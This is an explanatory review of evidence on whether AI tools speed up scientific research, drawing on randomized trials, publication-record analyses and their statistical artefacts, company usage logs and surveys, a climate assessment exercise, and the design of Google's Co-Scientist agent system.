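Hands-on laboratory work is a harder test for a language model, because much of the skill is physical. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, they worked on molecular biology tasks without a teacher, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant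 was in.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the full sequence of core tasks. Because these numbers are so small, the confidence interval ranges from AI making success about four times less likely to AI making it 2.6 times more likely.

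The finer measures mostly favoured AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and on all but one of the intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The result closest to a speedup came from the cell-growing task, which the AI group completed about six days sooner on average. The other tasks, and the core sequence as a whole, showed no clear difference in time.

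Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Perhaps the AI users became more realistic because a failed experiment is hard to ignore. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This evidence concerns only whether a chatbot can substitute for laboratory training, which in mid-2025 it could do to a modest extent at best. Trained biologists might gain less than the novices did because they need less of that help, or more because they are better at recognising bad advice. No trial with experienced laboratory scientists has shown which effect is larger.

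### Feedback on 31,020 manuscripts

The experiment that reached the most working scientists did not measure how long their work took. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose about half of 31,020 manuscripts posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. They emailed the researchers who had written those manuscripts a link to comments from a language model, along with suggested titles and a grammar check. The other researchers received nothing. Over the following month, the first group posted 12.55% more revised versions than the second.

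The percentage is large because revisions were rare, with a baseline of about 0.04 per paper. The difference was 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers, which comes to roughly 80 across the whole group that received feedback. Many authors probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments may well have been greater.

The authors had already written and posted their papers, so this isn't a speedup. Revising is extra work, and the feedback may have delayed the final versions of some papers. The papers may also have improved. In an exploratory comparison of old and new versions, Wang and colleagues found hints of more substantive changes, but they did not measure whether the science was better.

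How much the comments themselves mattered is also uncertain, because any email about a paper might remind its author to update it. Wang and colleagues argue against this explanation. Researchers who received feedback and had used little AI before also showed slightly more signs of AI writing in their papers over the next year, which suggests that they engaged with the content. A reminder could still account for part of the extra revisions.

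Feedback increased revisions by about 20% among authors outside English-speaking research environments and among those with less-cited work, but had no clear effect on their better-placed colleagues. Feedback may be most useful to people who otherwise receive little of it. However, finding a statistically clear effect in only one group does not prove that the effect differs between groups.

### Short tasks, older tools and few scientists

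Put on a common scale, the trials that timed people on real code or real papers give task speedups between 0.84 and 2.11.

| Trial | People | AI tools | Length of task | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 288 researchers, in teams | ChatGPT, 2024 | About 1.5 hours | 0.88, no clear difference |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | About 2 hours | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
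| METR, returning developers | 10 developers | Coding agents, from August 2025 | Chosen by developer | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| METR, new developers | 47 developers | Coding agents, from August 2025 | Chosen by developer | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Nadgir and colleagues | 5 data-science graduates | Codex with GPT-5.4, 2026 | Up to 3 hours | 2.11, probably higher |

The later trials in the table have higher figures, as one would expect if the tools were improving. But the people and tasks also changed, so the table cannot show how fast the speedup is growing. The only trial with a large number of researchers used the oldest AI. Its last session was in November 2024, and the paper appeared in June 2026, when the models it tested were long out of date. Even GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

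All of these tasks took hours. Active Site followed people for eight weeks, but they were novices working through set exercises. None of the trials followed a scientist from a question to an established result, so none measured a research speedup.

One planned trial would run long enough to count the papers that participants submit and publish. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, registered a study of 128 researchers, mainly doctoral students and junior female economists, to run from February 2026 to June 2028. The registry listed the trial as "in development" in January 2026. The comparison group will also get AI feedback, from a general-purpose model, so the trial will test whether a specialised tool is better than an ordinary one, not how much faster economists work with AI than without it.

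## Publication records: more papers per scientist

Publication records cover whole projects by millions of scientists over many years, which the trials could not. They show who published what and when, but usually not whether the authors used AI or how long the work took. Researchers therefore have to infer AI use, and much of the dispute over their findings is about how they do so. Their studies also measure how many papers scientists publish in a given period, rather than how long each project takes.

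### Detecting AI use

One method looks for signs of a language model in an abstract's wording. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. Their software uses the differences to estimate how much of a later abstract came from a language model, and it flags the abstract if the share exceeds a threshold such as 10%.

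Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, used a simpler version. They started with 65 words that earlier studies had linked to language models, such as "delve" and "tapestry", and kept the 12 whose use at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They counted an author as an AI user if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts after ChatGPT's release than before.

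Both methods miss scientists who use AI only for code or who heavily edit the text it writes, and neither identifies which co-author used it. Some scientists counted as non-users therefore do use AI, which tends to make the measured difference too small.

Another method looks for AI techniques named in the paper. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognise such papers from their titles and abstracts. This method identifies a different group of people as AI users. It includes a geologist who trained a neural network on earthquake records in 1998, but not a colleague who had ChatGPT polish her English last year.

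### Output before and after adoption

Kusumegi and colleagues, writing in Science in December 2025, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They excluded core AI research, which was growing quickly for other reasons. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the start of adoption, then compared the change in that author's monthly output with the change for similar authors whom the software never flagged. Adopters' output was higher by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology repository bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law.

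The gains were larger for authors who probably find it harder to write in English. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions. The increase ranged from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 23.7% to 46.2% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

### A gain that appears without AI

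In May 2026, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces an apparent gain even when AI has no effect. An author who posts more papers in a month has more chances to be flagged. If the software flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is:

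**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

With *p* = 0.2, that comes to 20% for one paper, 36% for two and 67% for five.

Suppose a mathematician never uses AI. Each month she posts either no papers or two, with equal probability, so she averages one. The software wrongly flags a fifth of her papers. Her first flag must come in a two-paper month, and the month before it cannot contain a flag. A month with no papers never contains a flag, but a two-paper month avoids one only 64% of the time, so the month before her first flag averages just 0.78 papers. The months after the flag have no such restriction, so they average one paper. Compared with the month before the flag, her output appears to rise by 28%.

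Comparing against authors who are never flagged does not remove the problem, because those authors meet the no-flag condition in every month. This lowers their output throughout, so it shows no jump.

Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output never changed and ran the simulation 1,000 times. When they dated adoption by the first flag, the standard statistical test showed a positive effect in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when they assigned the dates at random. They then rebuilt the original analysis from arXiv records and replaced the detector with triggers that contain no information about AI use.

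| What counted as "adoption" | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| First paper flagged by the AI detector | 43% |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| First paper flagged at random | 35% |
| First paper flagged by the detector, before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied that August in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the artefact was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. The artefact grows with the share of papers flagged, so random flags are a fair comparison only if they are as frequent as the detector's, which marked 14.7% of papers at the looser threshold and 5.4% at the stricter one. At those rates, estimated output was still about 13% and 20% higher with the detector's flags than with random flags. They added that if AI does raise output, random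 flags will also fall more often on its users, so the placebo estimate includes part of the real effect.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tried designs that the artefact cannot bias. In one, they took authors whom the detector had flagged in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. It was 17% or 25% higher, depending on the threshold. This comparison has no control group, and a low starting point may exaggerate the increase. Contaldi (2026) analysed arXiv's monthly totals in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* and found that submissions were in a post-pandemic trough until mid-2022. In another design, Kusumegi and colleagues included authors who would be flagged later in the control group, so that the artefact affected both groups. The gain was then about 7%, which they consider a lower bound.

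The 36.2% figure is therefore not a usable estimate of AI's effect. A smaller association remains on arXiv, probably between 7% and 25%, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. Renault and colleagues reanalysed only arXiv, but the larger figures for bioRxiv and SSRN use the same dating rule. The gap between language groups may also be inflated, because the artificial gain is larger for groups whose papers the detector flags more often.

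Selection effects remain even without the artefact. *Quantifying LLM Usage in Scientific Papers*, a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), estimates that AI-modified text was more common in papers whose first authors often post preprints. AI may have made those authors prolific, or prolific authors may have had more reason to try it.

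### Larger gains in journal articles

Filimonovic and colleagues studied journal articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, put AI users' productivity gain at 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. A revision a year later, with a longer record and a larger sample, puts it at 19% for 2023, 42% for 2024 and 72% for 2025. The revision compares 53,709 apparent AI users with as many apparent non-users, matched on their annual output and journals from 2019 to 2022, and on career length, field and other traits. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before ChatGPT. Since the average author published 0.64 papers in 2022, a 72% gain means roughly one extra paper every two years.

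This design is stronger because it matches authors on four years of history and does not date adoption by a first flag. Its results also support the finding about language, with a 2025 gain of 97% in countries linguistically distant from English and 57% in English-speaking ones.

But it still uses papers from after ChatGPT's release to decide who is a user, which could cause a similar problem. Suppose one abstract in ten contains a marker word by chance. An author with no marker words in her earlier abstracts would then have a 10% chance of being counted as a user if she published one later paper, and 41% if she published five. Matching on earlier output cannot correct for this. When Filimonovic and colleagues classified authors by their single-authored papers alone, the gain for 2025 fell to 52%, though that test also changed the sample. The 72% could well be too high, and the steady rise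 since 2023 may partly reflect marker words becoming more common.

Such comparisons are also getting harder to make. The title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) indicates that apparent non-users are now a minority in at least one large area of science. METR had a similar problem when developers refused to work without AI.

### Four decades of AI methods

The largest multiple comes from a January 2026 Nature paper by Hao and colleagues. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 (0.75%) that used AI methods. Scientists who had used such methods published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who had not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner than those who did not.

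These figures provide little evidence about ChatGPT or its successors. Only about the last two of the 45 years fall in what Hao and colleagues call the generative era, and they describe their results for it as preliminary. Common methods across the whole period included principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, and neural networks that classify images.

The threefold difference also doesn't measure how much AI changed anyone's output. A scientist counts as a user after a single AI paper, so, as with the flagged mathematician, those who publish more are more likely to be counted. If AI papers were scattered at random through the literature, someone with three papers would have a 2% chance of being a user, and someone with a hundred would have a 53% chance. AI users may also have had better computers, larger grants or more data to begin with. Hao and colleagues found that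 the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

Hao and colleagues' other main finding is that AI papers cover a narrower range of subjects. They used a language model to place each paper at a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely random batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many separate groups are working on one popular problem without building on each other's results. They also found that AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data. If that explains the narrowing, some of the additional papers will overlap, and a field will gain less than its paper count implies.

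Studies of language models suggest the opposite. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters cited more books, newer work and less-cited work. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that authors with more AI-like writing explored a wider range of topics, but notes that they may already have been more productive or interdisciplinary. These findings can all be true, because scientists could each explore more topics and still converge on the same ones. The studies also concern different tools. A neural network needs a large dataset to learn from, whereas a chatbot can help with a subject that has hardly any data.

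### The jump in 2026

Contaldi avoided the detection problem by not trying to identify AI users. He fitted a growth trend and a seasonal pattern to arXiv's monthly submissions and looked for dates when growth changed. Outside computer science, submissions grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, about the same as the archive's historical rate, so three years of chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers. That makes a very large early effect less plausible, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. If a fifth of authors had each written 10% more papers, the total would have risen by only 2%.

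Growth outside computer science then sped up sharply in early 2026, a few months after companies released AI agents built for long tasks. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions were about 17% above trend, though this varied greatly by field.

| Field (excluding papers also listed under computer science) | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6% | 44% |
| Statistics | 15% | 38% |
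| Quantum physics | 13% | 34% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 4% | 22% |
| Condensed matter physics | 9% | 17% |
| Astrophysics | 12% | 14% |
| High-energy physics, experiment | 14% | 11% |
| Quantitative biology | 20% | −3% |

Growth here is the change in January to September output from the same months a year earlier. Theorists and experimenters in high-energy physics are useful to compare because they share conferences, funders and publishing habits. Theorists can finish a paper at a desk, but experimenters have to wait for a detector to collect data. The faster growth among theorists is what the bottleneck formula predicts if AI speeds up reasoning, coding and writing but not measurement.

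Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, compared mathematics with a weighted mix of 18 other arXiv archives that had closely tracked it since 2018. From January to August 2026, mathematics had 11.9% more entries than the mix predicted, and other reasonable versions of the comparison gave 9.6% to 14.9%. Between 2022 and 2025 the yearly gap had never exceeded 2%. Their estimate is lower than Contaldi's 27% excess for mathematics partly because the other archives were also growing faster, and the comparison leaves out any gain they shared with mathematics.

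Neither analysis links particular papers to AI, so an unrelated change in the theoretical fields could produce the same pattern, though Contaldi knows of no such change. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the share of mathematics preprints that disclosed substantial AI use rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 14% in a sample from August. Contaldi counted 79% more mathematics submissions in August than a year earlier, so the increase made up about 44% of the August total. Papers that disclosed substantial AI use could account for at most about a third of that increase. The rest may come from authors who used AI without saying so, or from other causes.

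More papers per scientist also seems to explain only part of the jump. Monthly mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Contaldi attributes 67% of this growth to more authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. The 67% may partly reflect higher individual output, because someone who goes from one paper a year to two is also more likely to appear in any given September. Nee and colleagues compared eight-month windows and found that the share of authors with at least five submissions rose from 2.45% in 2025 to 3.80% in 2026.

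### Papers and discoveries

Even a perfectly measured rise in papers would not mean an equal rise in discoveries. Scientists can split projects into more papers or write up weak results that they would once have left unpublished. People objected to judging research by counting papers long before ChatGPT, but AI makes their objections more pressing because it reduces the effort of writing a paper, whether or not there is much to report.

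The evidence on quality is mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues scored abstracts for complexity, using sentence and word length, and checked which preprints a journal or conference had published by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Polished prose used to be a rough sign of careful work but no longer is in AI-assisted papers, so reviewers have a harder time screening the growing number of manuscripts. The reversal does not show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, and recent preprints had little time to get published.

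Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average prestige of the journals in which AI users published rose by about 1% in 2024 and 2025. AI users' output in the top 5% of journals grew by 81% by 2025, slightly more than their output elsewhere, so the additional papers were not all going to weak journals. However, these estimates use the same classification of users, and a journal's prestige is only a rough guide to the value of any one article.

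No comparable evidence exists yet for the jump in 2026. arXiv does not referee submissions, and Contaldi's data do not measure how many of the new mathematics papers contain correct and worthwhile results. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written work.

For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote a complete draft in about 3.75 hours, with some 60 interventions from him. He estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week, a self-reported speedup of roughly tenfold for a short, desk-based study with public data. He warns that in the affected fields, publication counts from after late 2025 are no longer comparable with earlier ones.

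## Surveys and usage logs: what scientists say and do

Publication records miss most of what scientists do with AI, because scripts, reading and abandoned ideas rarely appear in a paper. Surveys and usage logs cover this everyday work. A usage log is a company's record of the requests people sent to its AI and the answers they got. In the autumn of 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large study that combined such logs with a survey of scientists.

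| Study | Usage logs | People surveyed | What the survey added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codreanu and colleagues (Google) | Scientific work within 15 million Gemini interactions | More than 600 scientists | Nearly 7 hours saved a week |
| Liao and colleagues (OpenAI) | 580,186 messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 of those scientists | The same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI |
| Anthropic | 207,049 research sessions | 528 scientists | Which research activities matter most |

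All three companies sell the tools they studied. Google's study has co-authors at MIT FutureTech, but its three lead authors work at Google or Google DeepMind. OpenAI employs two of its study's three authors and pays the other as a contractor. OpenAI published a summary of the study on November 16, 2026, the day it announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would extend free ChatGPT access to as many as 200,000 researchers. Outsiders can't repeat the log analyses because the conversations are private. Even so, all three companies published some results that do little to promote their products, such as the time scientists spend checking AI output.

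### Many users, fewer heavy users

Independent surveys show that AI use among researchers has grown, but they differ on how many use it. The publisher Elsevier surveyed more than 2,200 researchers and found that 31% had used ChatGPT for work, according to Times Higher Education's *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024). Four months after that report, *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024; not the Liao who led OpenAI's study) found that 81% of 816 published authors had used language models in their research. Use is unlikely to have grown that much in four months. Elsevier's figure covers only ChatGPT, and the two surveys reached different people. Repeated surveys by the same organisation are a better guide to the trend, and Wiley's showed a steep rise within a year.

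People who answer surveys about AI often like it, which pushes these figures up. *How Are Academic Scientists Using AI in Teaching and Research?*, from CSTEPS, a research centre at Arizona State University, reports on a nationally representative sample of 232 science and engineering faculty in the United States. Of these, 65% used generative AI for teaching or research, and 20% used it for both. The share who used it for research may well have been lower than 65%, since some used it only to teach.

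Having used AI is also a poor measure of how much someone uses it. In Nature's 2023 poll, ten times as many readers had tried a chatbot as used one every day, and a similar gap has since appeared for agents. For *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang searched the public code of 15,933 scientists with active accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for traces of Anthropic's coding agent. By February 2026, only 331 (2.1%) had any. At about the same time, 39% of the economists in an Anthropic survey of quantitative social scientists said they used coding agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*. Yang's method misses private code and every competing agent, so 2.1% is too low. Anthropic recruited respondents by offering access to paid Claude accounts, so 39% is probably too high for economists in general.

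OpenAI's logs from early 2026 also suggest that many people used AI fairly lightly. In *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), the company counted roughly 1.3 million people a week who discussed advanced science or mathematics with ChatGPT. They sent almost 8.4 million messages on those subjects, or six to seven each on average. The count includes students and engineers as well as researchers. Such messages grew by nearly 47% during 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026).

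### What scientists ask for

Anthropic's study shows in the most detail which parts of research people use a language model for. The sessions date from August and September 2026 and all come from personal plans, so the study leaves out scientists who use Claude through an employer's account. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a language model decided whether each session was research, then assigned it to a field and to one of 7,262 tasks. The tasks come from SciNet, a catalogue that also estimates how long researchers spend on each one, so Anthropic could compare what people used Claude for with how researchers spend their time.

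| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

People used Claude mostly for analysis and writing, and drafting a manuscript was the most common single task. But scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas as most important to research results, followed by data gathering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists several of Anthropic's explanations for the mismatch. Gathering data often requires physical work. Some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas, or think AI is not yet good at generating them. Others may develop an idea during a session that the classifier labels as analysis.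 The survey is also hard to compare with the logs because its respondents were mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences, while computer science had the largest share of sessions.

The low figure for data gathering matters most for the speed of research. If data gathering stayed as slow as before and everything else took no time, research work would be at most 3.5 times as fast, according to the bottleneck formula. The true limit is somewhat higher, because AI can already help with data available online.

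Differences between fields follow the same pattern. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their subject accounts for 32.7% of Claude Code sessions. Mathematicians and statisticians also use Claude heavily relative to their numbers, while chemists, who work in laboratories, and medical researchers, who see patients, use it less. In 2026, arXiv submissions also grew fastest in mathematics and statistics. This is consistent with AI having caused some of the growth, but the logs do not link sessions to papers.

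Anthropic tested the classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels, and it got the field right 83% of the time and the exact task 69% of the time. Errors between similar tasks matter less in a table with broad categories, and Anthropic's main correlations barely changed when it kept only the sessions with high-confidence labels. The time estimates are harder to check because SciNet was also built with a language model.

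Liao and colleagues report that 68% of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, meaning they sent at least three such messages during the study. Anthropic's figure of 4.2% is a share of sessions rather than people, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A scientist who discusses ideas with an AI once a week and uses it for code and drafts every day would count toward the 68%, but only a small share of their sessions would count toward the 4.2%.

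Scientists also did much of the thinking themselves. In about 36% of their messages about ideas, they asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, in about 35% they brought a specific question for it to work on, and in about 23% they asked it to propose a research question (孙, 2026, *科学家拿AI干什么？OpenAI新报告揭秘*). 许 reports that Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, told Nature that using AI for ideas could draw researchers towards the same popular topics. Chris Liao, the study's lead author, said that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

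Requests for the AI to carry out research from start to finish made up only 0.4% of the average scientist's messages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). After about a third of requests, the scientist's next message on a scientific task in the same conversation asked for clarification, checking or a revision. The share was highest for writing, at 38%. Scientists may have followed up because the first answer was wrong or because it was good enough to be worth improving, so the rate is not an error rate. It also leaves out any checking that scientists did on paper or in their own code.

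Logs of conversations with Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude would also omit most work done with specialised models, which scientists in Google's survey used about as much as coding assistants.

### Seven hours a week

Google's respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week, which on a 40-hour week is a speedup of about 1.2, as in the wheat biologist's case. The exact figure depends on how they use the saved time. If they do the same work in 33 hours instead of 40, the speedup is 40/33, or 1.21. But respondents mostly put the time back into research, and if they now do in 40 hours what would once have taken 47, the speedup is 47/40, or 1.18. Many scientists work longer than 40 hours, and for someone who goes from 55 hours to 48, the speedup is only 1.15.

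The time savings are self-reported, so the figure could mislead in either direction. Someone who remembers how quickly a draft appeared but forgets the hour she later spent correcting it will report too large a saving. A scientist who used AI for an analysis she would otherwise have skipped saved no time on it, so a count of hours saved leaves out what she gained.

### "1.9 times as long"

OpenAI instead asked its respondents how long it would take them to do the same amount of work, at the same quality, without AI, according to EconoTimes. Their estimates averaged 1.9 times as long across eight kinds of scientific work. The condition about quality is useful because without it respondents could count a quick, poor draft as a gain. But the reported wording doesn't make clear whether they considered all their work of each kind or only the part they did with AI. If they considered only the AI-assisted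 part, the 1.9 figure doesn't cover the rest of their work.

Estimates varied widely between the eight kinds of work, from 1.35 for research administration to 2.83 for research software and code. An average across these categories equals the speedup on a working week only if it takes account of the hours spent on each. Suppose a scientist used to spend 30 hours a week on administration and 10 on code. At these rates the administration now takes 22.2 hours and the code 3.5, so the week's work gets done 1.55 times as fast, while the plain average of the two rates is 2.09.

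The respondents had all signed up for a ChatGPT research plan, which also makes a high figure more likely. Even so, 45.4% of them named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, more than named any other.

OpenAI could have compared researchers who received its plan with similar researchers who did not. In an August update to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), the company said it had received more than 13,000 applications and would choose its first group by lottery. Because the lottery made the losers much like the winners, OpenAI could have asked both groups about their output some months later. Many of the losers would still have used some form of AI, so the comparison would have measured the value of the better plan, not of AI as a whole. The 1.9 estimate was made without such a comparison. OpenAI has since switched to first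 come, first served after feedback from researchers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), which rules out a random comparison in later rounds. Anthropic may get closer to one, since it recruited its social scientists for an experiment and has said that it will publish the results later.

OpenAI's most quoted finding, that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery, is a forecast. Respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% of the 250 who answered thought AI would bring it sooner. Their answers can be turned into expected research speedups:

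| Expected arrival | Implied research speedup | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years sooner | 1.4 or more | 72% |
| At least 7 years sooner | 3.3 or more | 21.6% |

A tenfold speedup would bring the discovery nine years sooner, so nearly four-fifths of these enthusiastic users expected much less than a century of progress in a decade. Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic, and 31% of them expected the discovery within three years, compared with 10% of engineers. About half of the reasons respondents gave for their optimism were that AI helps them finish research tasks faster. When asked what limits their work, 51.8% chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% a lack of funding and 25.5% the difficulty of validating or reproducing results. AI could plainly help with the first, but it is less clear how it would relieve the other two.

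### How 1.2 and 1.9 can both be right

A speedup of 1.9 would save 19 hours if it applied to a whole 40-hour week, but Google's respondents reported saving seven. Part of the difference must come from the samples, since OpenAI surveyed people who had sought out a better AI plan, while only about half of Google's respondents used AI every day.

But the two figures could describe the same scientist. If 15 hours of her old week went 1.9 times faster, that work would now take just under eight hours. She would save about seven hours, and her week as a whole would go 1.2 times faster. OpenAI's question would measure the speedup on those tasks, while Google's would measure the hours saved across all her work.

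SciNet's estimates suggest that 15 hours of research a week is a reasonable guess. According to 박's account of them, researchers spend 63.4% of their working time on teaching, reviewing and other activities outside their own research, which leaves 14.6 hours of research in a 40-hour week. Doing all of it at 1.9 times the speed would save 6.9 hours, almost exactly what Google's respondents reported. The match is partly luck, because scientists also use AI for teaching and administration and do not use it for all of their research, and because the three companies studied different people. Still, it shows that the surveys need not contradict each other.

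Both figures are self-reported, so their agreement doesn't confirm them. Self-reports can be wrong: developers in METR's study believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Estimates from staff at AI companies have the same weakness.

### A climate report in 46.5 hours

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports both participants' estimates and a record of the time they actually spent in one small exercise. In November and December 2025, 13 climate scientists used a Gemini-based writing assistant to assess whether a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents is stable. The exercise followed the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, in which experts weigh conflicting studies and agree on what they show. The assistant drafted an outline and then each section. The scientists rewrote and extended the drafts over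 104 versions, producing a report of about 8,000 words.

The 13 of them spent a combined 46.5 hours logged in to the tool. They estimated that comparable work would normally take 100 to 200 person-hours, a self-reported speedup of 2.1 to 4.3 times.

When asked directly how much faster the work had gone, however, 38% of them said at least seven times. That would put the usual time at about 326 hours or more (7 × 46.5), well above the top of the group's own estimate. The same people gave noticeably different speedups for the same report, only a few weeks after writing it, depending on how they were asked. Surveys that ask scientists about all their work over several months are unlikely to be more exact.

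The 46.5 hours may also be too low. The tool did not record reading or proofreading that scientists did elsewhere, although it may have counted some idle time as work. The developers had collected about 1,660 papers on the subject beforehand, which saved the scientists some searching. Even with no time spent writing, 46.5 hours would allow only about 40 minutes for each of the 67 papers in the report's final reference list. The participants already had broad expertise, but only a minority had published on these currents. Buck and colleagues call the report a solid basis for a manuscript, so the time does not include peer review or the revisions that would follow.

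The 13 scientists kept most of the text that the assistant drafted, but 58.3% of the final content came from them. The assistant sometimes invented facts, gave in too easily when challenged or struggled to combine numbers from different studies. The scientists co-wrote the paper with staff of Google DeepMind, which built the assistant, and no comparison group wrote the same report without the assistant.

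Even the most favourable estimate is of hours of labour, not calendar time, so the report may have taken far less effort without being finished any sooner. The exercise took five weeks, and each scientist spent about three and a half hours in the tool. Without AI, 200 person-hours would have come to about 15 hours each, or three hours a week, which busy people could also have managed in five weeks.

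## Case reports of AI co-scientist systems

An AI co-scientist is a system of AI agents meant to help with new research, whereas the climate scientists in Buck and colleagues' exercise used AI to assess existing research. These systems propose hypotheses, and some also analyse data or plan experiments. Most of the evidence on them comes from case reports, which describe single projects and usually have the system's developers among their authors. One such report led to a widely repeated claim that Google's system took two days on a problem that had taken microbiologists a decade.

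### How Google's Co-Scientist works

Google introduced Co-Scientist in February 2025 and published a peer-reviewed account in Nature in May 2026. In that account, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a set of agents that all run on the same language model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions. A scientist types in a research goal, which can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers, and adds constraints such as the techniques available in the laboratory. The software then repeats a cycle:

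1. A generation agent searches the web for papers, summarises them and drafts hypotheses. It refines some drafts by writing out an imaginary debate between experts.
2. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for errors and novelty, first without a literature search and then with one. It can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check them one by one.
3. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time, as in a chess tournament.
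4. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the hypotheses at the top of the ranking, and the new versions join the tournament.
5. A meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep recurring, and the software adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses. In the standard Elo system, the difference between two ratings *R* predicts the result of a match:

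**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))**

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of winning a match between them. Across 203 research goals, the best ratings rose as the system ran longer. But Gemini picks the winner of each match, so a high rating shows that Gemini tends to pick that hypothesis over others, which doesn't establish that the hypothesis is true.

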